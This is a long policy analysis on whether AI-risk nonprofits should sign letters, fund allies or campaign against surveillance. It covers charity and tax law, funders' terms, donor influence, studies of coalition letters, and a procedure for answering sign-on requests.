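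The Charity Commission's *Political activity and campaigning by charities* explains that a charity cannot campaign for a worthwhile cause that is unrelated to its purpose. An animal sanctuary, for example, could not campaign for human rights overseas, but a charity that relieves poverty abroad could if it showed that those particular rights would reduce poverty. A British charity for preventing catastrophes would similarly have to explain how limits on police facial recognition would help prevent one. This is close to the mission test described earlier, except that the trustees would be breaking charity law if they campaigned without a good answer. They should keep a written record of their reasoning, which the commission may ask about if something goes seriously wrong.

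An American charity also has to follow the purpose in its charter, but its lobbying limit is the same whether it lobbies on data brokers or AI safety. English trustees could legally spend far more on one bill than an American charity could, but they would have to justify even much smaller actions.

The English definition of political activity also covers pressing a government department, which usually isn't lobbying in the United States. It doesn't cover pressing a private company or demanding that officials obey an existing law. So a charity could campaign against a spyware seller more easily than against the ministry that buys from it, although either campaign must further the charity's purpose.

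An organization founded solely to win a treaty against superintelligence might not qualify as a charity, because the commission rejects applicants that can achieve their purpose only by changing the law. Such an organization can register as an ordinary nonprofit company, and a charity may work alongside it.

Scotland has its own charity regulator, OSCR. Its *Charities and campaigning on political issues guidance* tells a charity that campaigns with non-charities to make sure its partners' links to parties or candidates don't compromise its independence. A Scottish charity would therefore have needed to think hard before signing the March letter on data brokers alongside Progressive Democrats of America.

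### What funders of AI safety will pay for

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. It advises several donors, mainly Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its most detailed public statement on AI policy grants, a *Request for Proposals* that closed in January 2026, excluded work that was unlikely to have "major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". The request didn't mention surveillance, so an applicant would have had to explain the connection, perhaps by citing the danger of a small group using AI to take power.

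Other parts of the call matter to a group that already has a grant. Coefficient Giving expected groups seeking general support to have plans that closely matched their previous successful work, and told those with very different plans to apply for a project grant instead. It preferred first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year. A campaigner who cost $200,000 a year would barely reach that range, and adding a few signatures would cost too little to need its own grant. Coefficient Giving also discouraged new organizations with broad or multifaceted objectives, and advised them to become good at one thing before gradually adding others. That advice is for new organizations, but it suggests how the staff might react to a small AI group that wanted a privacy department.

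The people making these decisions have changed since then. In July, Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that Watney would oversee the funder's work on US AI policy. Watney came from the Institute for Progress, a think tank he co-founded. A grantee would do better to ask his team than to rely on a call that has closed.

Money for lobbying can come through a separate body, which still uses the old name. Grantable's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* explains that the fund supports both charities and 501(c)(4) groups, which may use its money for direct or grassroots lobbying. The fund also lobbies on its own behalf. Legis1, a site that tracks Congress, lists two reports for the second quarter of 2026, each disclosing $110,000 for the same lobbying firm. Neither report names an area of interest, so we can't tell from them whether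 surveillance is a concern of the fund.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is more openly interested in liberty. Outside evaluators recommend its grants, most of them to be funded by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Since 2024 it has had a "Freedom Track" because, as its *S-Process Tracks* puts it, AI is "a force-multiplier for those who wish to control others". Its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* lists privacy and freedom of association among the liberties it hopes to protect. The track's evaluators had $2 million to $4 million to recommend this year. The track is a clear invitation for frontier-risk groups to seek funding for work on surveillance.

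But the fund's past choices suggest less support for campaigns against surveillance. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, evaluators on the Freedom Track recommended $13.99 million in 2025, several times their planned budget. Much of this went to AI safety research and policy groups, including MIRI. Applications aimed at freedom alone received $1.11 million from all the evaluators, about 3 percent of the round. EFF, EPIC and the ACLU aren't on the published list, though they may not have applied. The list does include $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, which has written against government purchases of location data, and $516,000 for Encode.

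Nearly all the listed grants are for general support, so recipients can decide whether to sign a letter. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also says it generally doesn't track what grantees do afterwards, although the organization that pays out the money may have its own reporting rules. Recipients have more reason to worry about their next application, when different evaluators may ask why an AI safety group spent the year working on data brokers.

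The Future of Life Institute, which also makes grants, signed the March letter, so it would be odd for it to object to a grantee signing a similar one. It could still object if a grantee spent a grant for a biosecurity project on campaigning against surveillance. A group with a grant from the institute or from the Omidyar Network (the philanthropy of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar) should check whether the agreement states a purpose for the money, bans lobbying or requires grantees to report a change of plans. If the agreement is unclear, the group should send the program officer a short email.

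### Donors who hold shares in AI companies

Much more money may soon come from people who work at AI companies. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects many of them to become very rich as their employers go public, and to start spending on policy within about a year. He reports that their views vary enormously. Some want to keep the most powerful models inside the companies, while others think public release is the only way to make them safe. Some favor nationalization, and the group includes both Republicans and Democrats. He doesn't describe their views on warrants or immigration enforcement, so an organization shouldn't assume they would welcome or dislike a surveillance campaign.

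The form of a gift also affects how it can be spent. Leicht is thinking mainly of donations for political spending, which a 501(c)(4) or a political action committee can accept. But employees with valuable shares get a tax deduction only if they give to charities, and many will probably use donor-advised funds, accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. This money must serve charitable purposes. Charities might become much richer without being able to lobby much more, since their lobbying allowance is capped at $1 million.

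None of this money is certain. EA Funds, which makes grants in several fields, is starting a fund for early-stage AI projects partly to prepare for this money, but its announcement includes a warning that future funding is "far from guaranteed". A group that hired a surveillance campaigner now, expecting a gift from an Anthropic employee in 2027, would be taking a big risk.

Critics also worry that donors with AI shares will discourage grantees from criticizing AI companies. The worry is reasonable, especially when the grantee works on surveillance. A donor with Anthropic shares might like a campaign to close the data broker loophole, which Anthropic also wants closed, but be less pleased if the group asked whether Anthropic let its models analyze Section 702 data.

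The available evidence, though thin, doesn't show donors doing this. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic in 2021. Yet Tallinn's 2025 grant list includes up to $1.6 million for MIRI, most of it to match other people's donations, and MIRI's proposed treaty would end much of Anthropic's business. In late 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, responded to people online who doubted that its grantees could speak freely by posting examples of staff and grantees criticizing leading AI companies (lukeprog, in *lukeprog's quick takes*). A colleague had picked whatever examples were convenient, and two of the people turned out not to be grantees, so the list shows that such criticism happens but not how common it is.

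One of Muehlhauser's critics made the narrower claim that publicly criticizing Good Ventures or Moskovitz could reduce a group's chance of a grant. The critic gave no example, and one would be hard to find, because groups that keep quiet to please a donor or never apply leave no record.

Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told his team it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He described the boundary as fuzzy, and said his team recommended such work to other donors and that finding good projects was harder than finding money. His critic replied that Good Ventures supplied so much of the money that its reluctance would still discourage people. If the limit still applies, it could matter for the warrant campaign, where a risk group might add most by working with conservatives. A group planning such a partnership should ask early which donor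 would pay for it.

A charity can reduce its dependence on donors by telling the main ones in advance which companies and agencies it may criticize, and by refusing any grant that would let the donor approve its statements. It should also disclose any relevant investments it knows its largest donors hold, since an opponent will probably find them anyway.

### Pressure from the government

Since 2025, nonprofits have also had to consider whether criticizing the government could put their tax exemption at risk. In May 2025, President Trump wrote that the government was going to take away Harvard's exemption, but a threat like that doesn't itself remove an exemption. The IRS has to examine the organization first, the organization can appeal, and a federal statute forbids the president from requesting an audit of a particular taxpayer.

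In September 2025, Trump signed a memorandum on political violence that directed the IRS to make sure tax-exempt organizations weren't financing such violence, and to refer suspected cases to the Justice Department. The memorandum didn't change the tax rules for charities. It listed "extremism on migration" among the beliefs it described as common in violent groups. A group that peacefully opposes immigration surveillance isn't financing violence, but it has more reason to worry about an overzealous investigator than a group that wants the government to need a warrant for location data.

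Congress has considered several measures against nonprofits without passing them. In 2025, House Republicans drafted a provision that would have let the Treasury suspend the tax exemption of groups it considered supporters of terrorism, then removed it from their budget bill. The House also voted to raise taxes on the largest private foundations, but the Senate dropped the increase. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *New Coalition Will Fight Taxes on Nonprofits* (2025) reports that more than 60 associations formed a lobbying coalition that October because they expected further attempts. The most likely targets were organizations that compete with businesses, such as hospitals and insurers, so a new tax would probably affect a small AI charity only through its funders.

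In a July 2025 court filing, the IRS took the position that the Johnson Amendment, which bans charities from supporting candidates, does not stop a church from endorsing a candidate to its own congregation during services. The filing was about houses of worship, so a risk group should assume that the full ban still applies to it. Public Citizen's *Over 1,000 Charitable Nonprofits Launch National Sign-On Letter to Defend Nonpartisanship* reports that nonprofits have objected to the administration's efforts to weaken the law. Many charities want to keep the ban because it gives them an easy way to refuse politicians and donors who ask for an endorsement.

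An investigation can be expensive even if the charity has done nothing wrong. Suppose that responding to one would cost $100,000 in legal fees. If signing a letter on data brokers raised the chance of an investigation by 0.1 percentage points, the expected cost would be $100, a quarter of the cost of the staff time for signing. If a public campaign against ICE raised the chance by 2 points, the expected cost would be $2,000. These figures are invented. Neither expected cost would decide the matter for a group with $3 million, but a group with only two months of savings might not survive a $100,000 bill, so it should consider the worst case as well as the expected cost.

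A charity that has filed Form 5768, recorded its lobbying hours and kept the board's reasons for each campaign can answer most questions about its tax exemption quickly. If Congress takes up a bill that would affect that exemption, the charity can also lobby members directly against it without using its lobbying allowance, because the regulation exempts self-defense. Asking the public to call Congress about the bill would still count toward the allowance.

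## Choosing between signing, funding, joint statements and running a campaign

Tax law and funders' terms mostly restrict lobbying, so an organization can still take part in a campaign against surveillance in several ways. The table compares seven of them. The hours for signing a letter, lending an expert and running a campaign come from the earlier worked example. The other figures are guesses, which a group should replace with its own estimates.

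| Form | Staff time | Visibility | Control over the text | Ease of withdrawal | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice to allies | 5 to 20 hours | Low, unless someone leaks it | None over what allies publish | Easy | Small, unless allies lack the knowledge |
| Signature | 4 hours | Low on a long list, higher on a short one | Usually none | Hard after publication, but no more work follows | Very small |
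| Jointly drafted statement | 40 hours | Medium | Shared, and each signer can refuse a sentence | Easy until publication | Small, perhaps more if the signers rarely agree |
| Court brief | 20 hours to join, 150 to write | Low outside the court | Shared or full | Hard after filing | Unknown |
| Lending an expert | 100 hours | Medium, high at a public hearing | Full over prepared remarks, little over questions | Easy until the hearing | Moderate if lawmakers wouldn't otherwise hear the evidence |
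| Grant to a specialist group | 30 hours, plus the money | Low | Little or none | Hard until the grant ends | Depends on the grantee |
| Own campaign | 2,000 hours a year | High | Full | Hard, because of staff and allies | Small for each hour spent |

At the costs estimated earlier, $50,000 pays for three months of a risk group's own campaigner or four months of an EPIC employee, so a grant to EPIC is usually the better purchase. But if the EPIC employee achieved as much each month as the campaigner in the worked example, the grant would still be worth only about a sixth as much as spending the same money on the group's core bill. Grants may also become public, because American charities generally have to list them in public tax returns.

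A court brief lets organizations support the same result without agreeing on much else. In Anthropic's California case, the libertarian Cato Institute and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, both signed EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026). The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation filed its own brief for the company, according to Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Watchdog Group Files Brief Slamming Federal Actions Against Anthropic* (2026). Tech Justice Law's *Tech and Human Rights Groups File Amicus Brief* (2026) announced a brief in support of neither party, in which five groups argued that technology companies as well as the government have a duty to protect civilians. A risk group that wanted to discuss surveillance without defending Anthropic could also have filed a brief supporting neither party.

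It is hard to tell whether these briefs mattered. Anthropic won in California but lost in the D.C. Circuit, where the ACLU had filed *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), written with CDT.

Employees can also take part as individuals. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026) describes a brief the organization filed for dozens of scientists and researchers at OpenAI and Google, who signed in their personal capacities. Signing individually suits a risk group whose staff agree with a position its board doesn't want to adopt. Outsiders will still notice where the signers work, so the director should know beforehand.

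### Whether letters influence legislators

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on sign-on letters to Congress. The closest large study, *Cue-Taking in Congress* (Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig, 2019), used nearly 100,000 "Dear Colleague" letters from 1999 to 2010. House members send these letters to one another to win support for a bill, and often name the organizations that endorse it. The study also scored each organization by how well connected it was, based on which groups had signed court briefs together.

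Early on, one well-connected supporter helped a bill gain many more cosponsors. The model predicted 33 cosponsors for an average bill endorsed only by unconnected groups, and 51 if an organization as well connected as Planned Parenthood endorsed it. Matching that would take 61 endorsements from groups with average or weaker connections. By the time of a floor vote, the number of endorsements still made a measurable difference, but the groups' connections did not. The predicted chance of passing the House was 9 percent with no endorsements, 10 percent with ten and 20 percent with 75.

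Going from no endorsing organizations to 75 is therefore associated with a gain of 11 percentage points, or about 0.15 points per organization. The worked example used only 0.002 points for the group's own signature, which made signing worth an eighth as much as core work. If the endorsements caused the whole difference and the group's signature added 0.15 points, signing would be worth about nine times as much as core work.

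The endorsements almost certainly didn't cause all of the apparent effect, because popular bills attract endorsements and sponsors choose which supporters to mention. Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues accounted for some of this, such as whether a bill was major legislation and whether its sponsor chaired a committee. Still, a signature breaks even with core work if about a tenth of the apparent effect is real, which is quite possible. The researchers removed the few letters that opposed bills, so their results don't cover requests like the one in November to keep Section 702 out of the defense bill.

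Two other studies looked at letters that interest groups wrote themselves. Adams and Mosk collected letters from consumer groups and finance trade associations about 821 bills introduced between 1999 and 2018. The positions in both kinds of letter predicted how members of Congress voted. On average, members seemed more responsive to the consumer groups, which had much less money, although members who received contributions from trade associations were more responsive to the associations.

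*Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?* (Cohen, Struthers and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,914 California bills related to the effects of climate change. A bill with no letters of support had about a 52 percent chance of getting through committee, compared with 84 percent for one with many letters from varied groups. The study's score combines the number of letters with the variety of the writers, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The relationship also disappeared when ten or more major lobbying organizations wrote in support. Large, experienced organizations already support the campaign for warrants, so a small group's letter may add less to that campaign than to a neglected bill.

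Experiments on private lobbying are less encouraging. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) describes four experiments in which three lobbyists gave randomly chosen state legislators information about pending bills. The lobbying had no measurable effect on whether the legislators publicly supported the bills. One lobbyist, a disabled veteran with good contacts in the legislature, met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. When a legislative staffer gave other legislators the same information, their support rose by about 4 percentage points.

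The experiments covered veterans' benefits and college funding, and three of the four relied on emails and counted tweets, so they may not apply to a hearing in Congress. But they are a reason to doubt the half point that the worked example gave expert testimony. They also suggest that if lawmakers trust their own staff more than outsiders, a risk group should have its expert offer evidence on location data to committee staff and the Congressional Research Service as well as to members.

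### A letter with three signers and a letter with 133

The Alliance for Secure AI signed both kinds of letter within a month, the February letter with Common Cause and Young Americans for Liberty and the March letter from 133 organizations.

A short letter from an unusual combination of groups may be better for getting a committee to consider a bill, while a long list of signers may be better for a floor vote. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz reports that large coalitions tended to do worse than small ones at getting committee consideration, all else equal. Variety among the supporters helped, and it helped more when the parties divided control of the government. From January, Democrats will control Congress under a Republican president, as they did in 2007 and 2008, one of the periods he studied. For floor votes, Box-Steffensmeier and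 colleagues found that having more supporters helped.

However, a varied coalition doesn't need signers from both political camps. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, found that federal agencies' preference for varied coalitions did not extend to bipartisan ones. Love (2021), in *Party Differences in Response to Interest Group Signals*, a master's thesis on more than 6,000 bills, found that Democrats were less likely to cosponsor a bill when its supporters were ideologically diverse. A libertarian co-signer might put off some of the Democrats a group wants to persuade. The stronger reason to recruit one is to protect the group from a partisan label.

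That label matters more when a group leaves its usual subject. *Issue Partisanship and Incentives to Polarize* (Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz, 2022) argues that interest groups take positions outside their main issue partly to show loyalty to one party, and lose access to the other by doing so. The votes on which groups took these positions did divide the parties more, but only by 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study didn't measure whether the groups lost access. If the theory is right, a letter about warrants is fairly safe, because the issue splits both parties, while a Republican aide could easily read a letter about ICE as a declaration of loyalty to the Democrats.

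Each signer is also more responsible for the wording of a letter with three signers than of one with 133, where nobody would expect each signer to have checked every phrase. In the February letter, which Common Cause published, the three groups wrote that a Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons requires "meaningful human control". The directive actually requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a looser standard. The mistake is small, but an opponent could use it to question the expertise of the Alliance for Secure AI, the AI specialist among the three.

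Organizers who seek many signers instead give up control over who signs. CCD (2019), a coalition of national disability organizations, tells its members that outside groups should sign its letters only in rare cases, and state and local groups almost never, because the coalition is known for speaking from a national perspective. The March letter's signers included local political chapters, which made the list longer but also easier to dismiss. ARI's June letter, which the Consumer Federation of America published with 14 names, is a reasonable compromise because the list was short enough for an aide to read in full.

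### Answering a request to sign

Most requests will be for a signature, and they often come with little notice. EFF's *Building Coalitions*, a guide for organizers, estimates that collecting signatures takes two days to three weeks. A risk group can handle a request in six steps.

1. Read the whole letter and open its links. The March letter from Demand Progress doesn't mention immigration, but one link leads to an NPR story about ICE's surveillance. A group that avoids immigration could still sign, but it should know about the link before a reporter asks. River Network's *Sample Sign On Procedure* (2019) suggests signing only if the organization agrees with every major point and can explain it.
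2. Ask who has signed and who else the organizers have invited. EFF warns organizers that asking some groups may make others wary, so they should understand the question. The list can change, so ask again just before publication.
3. Compare the demands with the group's own proposals and with letters it has already signed. NFID's *Advocacy Policy* (2025), from a foundation that works on infectious diseases, gives staff the job of checking for conflicts with earlier letters. A frontier-risk group should also apply its one-sentence principle here, in case the letter would rule out its chip or cloud policy.
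4. Get approval from someone who doesn't run the surveillance work. NFID requires at least three members of its executive committee. A small group might let its director approve a letter on purchased data but require the board chair's agreement on police or immigration.
5. Write down the reason. League of Women Voters Minnesota's *Policies & Guidance* makes whoever brings a request cite the official position that justifies signing and say what would happen if the league didn't sign. The second question is useful because the honest answer will often be "nothing". Keep the final text and the approver's name and date with the reason, including when the answer is no.
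6. Reply by the deadline. Organizers often have a later, firmer deadline for groups that need more time, so it is worth asking. If the group agrees with the aim but not the letter, it can offer a statement in its own words, which EFF encourages organizers to accept.

A group that objects to one sentence should ask for a change early. Beyond Plastics' *How to Create an Organizational Sign On Letter* advises organizers to consider showing important partners a draft first, because this makes them more likely to sign, but warns that it can cause delay. Once a hundred groups have approved the text, the organizers will probably refuse a change because they would have to tell all of them about it.

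Approval can easily take longer than a letter's organizers allow. The Minnesota league asks for three business days' notice, and it lets two trusted coalitions add its name to certain kinds of letter without asking each time. Giving partners that permission would be risky for a group new to surveillance policy, since its allies want more than it does. The board would be safer approving a demand in advance instead of a partner. For example, staff could sign any letter that asks only that agencies get a court order before buying Americans' data, as long as the letter passes the other checks.

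### Results for the four test campaigns

The results below are for a frontier-risk group that wants to prevent an AI-enabled dictatorship and has staff who can test AI models but no surveillance lawyers. As in the worked example, it values each surveillance measure a quarter as much as its own safety bill. It needs votes from both parties if it lobbies Congress for that bill, but not if it works mainly in a state legislature with a large Democratic majority. A group that worries only about losing control of AI would stay out of all four campaigns.

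For the warrant campaign, the checks favor lending an expert and signing a short letter about purchased data. A group that needs both parties should look for conservative co-signers and leave the issue of Section 702 searches to others. If signing carries a 1 percent chance of losing an important Republican, more than a third of the apparent effect of endorsements would have to be real for the signature to do as much good as harm, unless it also gained the group allies. Joining another long, mostly progressive list probably isn't worth that risk. A group that doesn't need Republicans can sign the long letters, and can also endorse a warrant for searches if it is willing to oppose a compromise without one. Neither group should hire a campaigner. If Congress settles the matter in this month's defense bill, groups may only have time to sign a letter or quickly answer a committee's question.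 There would be little reason to lend an expert if tests showed that AI adds little to what agencies can already learn from location records.

Bans on police facial recognition fit the mission of catastrophic-risk organizations poorly, and these organizations would probably add little to the campaign. They should leave it to the ACLU and Fight for the Future, whether or not they need Republican support. They could still give private advice if an ally asked how well current software identifies people in a crowd. A bill to stop police and federal agents from identifying everyone at a protest would fit their mission better. An organization that doesn't need Republican support could sign a letter for that bill. One that does should first pay for a few poll questions, because it has little idea how Republicans would react.

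On commercial spyware, a risk group can probably help more by sharing expertise than by lending its name. A group that studies AI hacking could advise Citizen Lab or Access Now on how soon governments may be able to break into phones without buying a commercial product. If a congressional committee considered a statute to replace the 2023 executive order, the group could offer it an expert as well. Groups with or without this expertise could sign a letter supporting the statute, but a group that needs support from both parties should talk to a few Republican offices first, since the law would restrict a Republican president. A group with no staff who understand hacking has little reason to do more than sign.

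Groups that need both parties and groups that don't should differ most on immigration surveillance. If signing a letter against ICE has a 10 percent chance of losing an important Republican's support, the signature would have to help nearly three times as much as it appears to for the benefit to match the expected loss. A group that needs both parties therefore shouldn't sign. It can support rules on buying and sharing records that apply to every agency, which would also restrict ICE. Funding an immigration group instead would not keep its involvement secret. A group that doesn't need Republicans could sign a letter asking for limits on sharing files with ICE, or fund a specialist such as Just Futures Law. It should still avoid campaigns against single contracts, which do little for its mission, and should allow for the risk of a government investigation.

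The 1 and 10 percent figures are invented, and they strongly affect the results. A group whose staff know the relevant committee members should use the staff's estimates instead. If the staff thought a letter about ICE was no riskier than one about data brokers, most of the difference between the two campaigns would disappear.

### How each form goes wrong

Private advice goes wrong when an ally shares it. The ally might attach a risk group's memo to a press release, or tell a senator that the group supports a bill when the group only explained how a model works. An early warning sign is a request to forward the memo or mention the group by name. It is safest to write every memo as though a hostile aide will read it, and to say in the first line whether the group has a position on the bill.

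The usual problem after signing is that allies expect more. The organizers may start to assume that the group will sign whatever comes next, or the group may find its name on a statement it has never seen. EFF tells organizers not to issue later statements without the signers' consent, so a group can reasonably ask for a correction the same day, and objecting is much harder once it has let two such statements pass.

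An opponent may also cite the signature against a bill the group supports. Suppose a group signs a letter warning of mass surveillance and then supports the Chip Security Act. A reporter or committee aide will probably ask how the two positions fit together before anyone raises it at a hearing. Staff need to give the same answer, so the group should agree on two or three sentences before it signs, for example that the chip bill tracks equipment while the letter was about people's movements. If nobody can write those sentences, the group should decline to sign or change its position on the bill.

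Joint statements tend to become vague, because the easiest way to settle a disagreement is to delete the disputed sentence. If the demand in a draft has weakened from a court order for purchased data to "appropriate safeguards", the organization should consider leaving. Partners can also disagree later about who speaks for them. Alliance for Justice's *Coalition Checklist* (2018) includes a model sign-on agreement and sample rules for running a coalition, which partners could adapt to settle who may speak to reporters and how a member can leave.

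A brief can tie a group to a company or to an argument the group doesn't need. For example, news reports may describe the group as "backing Anthropic" when it meant to write about surveillance. An expert at a hearing faces a similar risk, since a lawmaker may ask about deportations instead of location data. The questions that committee staff send beforehand often show whether this is likely. The expert should practice saying that the group has no position and be willing to add nothing more.

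The worst surprise for a funder is a grantee taking a position that the funder rejects. A risk group might support a civil liberties organization's work on data brokers, and the organization might then testify against identity checks for cloud customers. Signs of such a disagreement usually appear in the organization's public comments on earlier rules, so before making the grant, the group should read what the organization has said about each of the group's monitoring proposals. Limiting the grant to one project helps only a little, because it frees the organization's other money for other work. If they still end up disagreeing, the group can state its own view and decide later whether to renew the grant. Demanding a retraction would damage the grantee's independence, which is part of what makes its work credible.

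A group's own campaign can attract a lot of public support and still have no effect on policy. *Policy Influence*, a study of federal rulemaking, found little evidence that public pressure campaigns directly make lobbying more successful, although coalitions did better when they got more members of Congress involved. If the campaigner's reports to the board are mostly about petition signatures and press coverage, the board should ask which lawmakers have changed their position. If none have after six months, the board can end the campaign before the agreed date.
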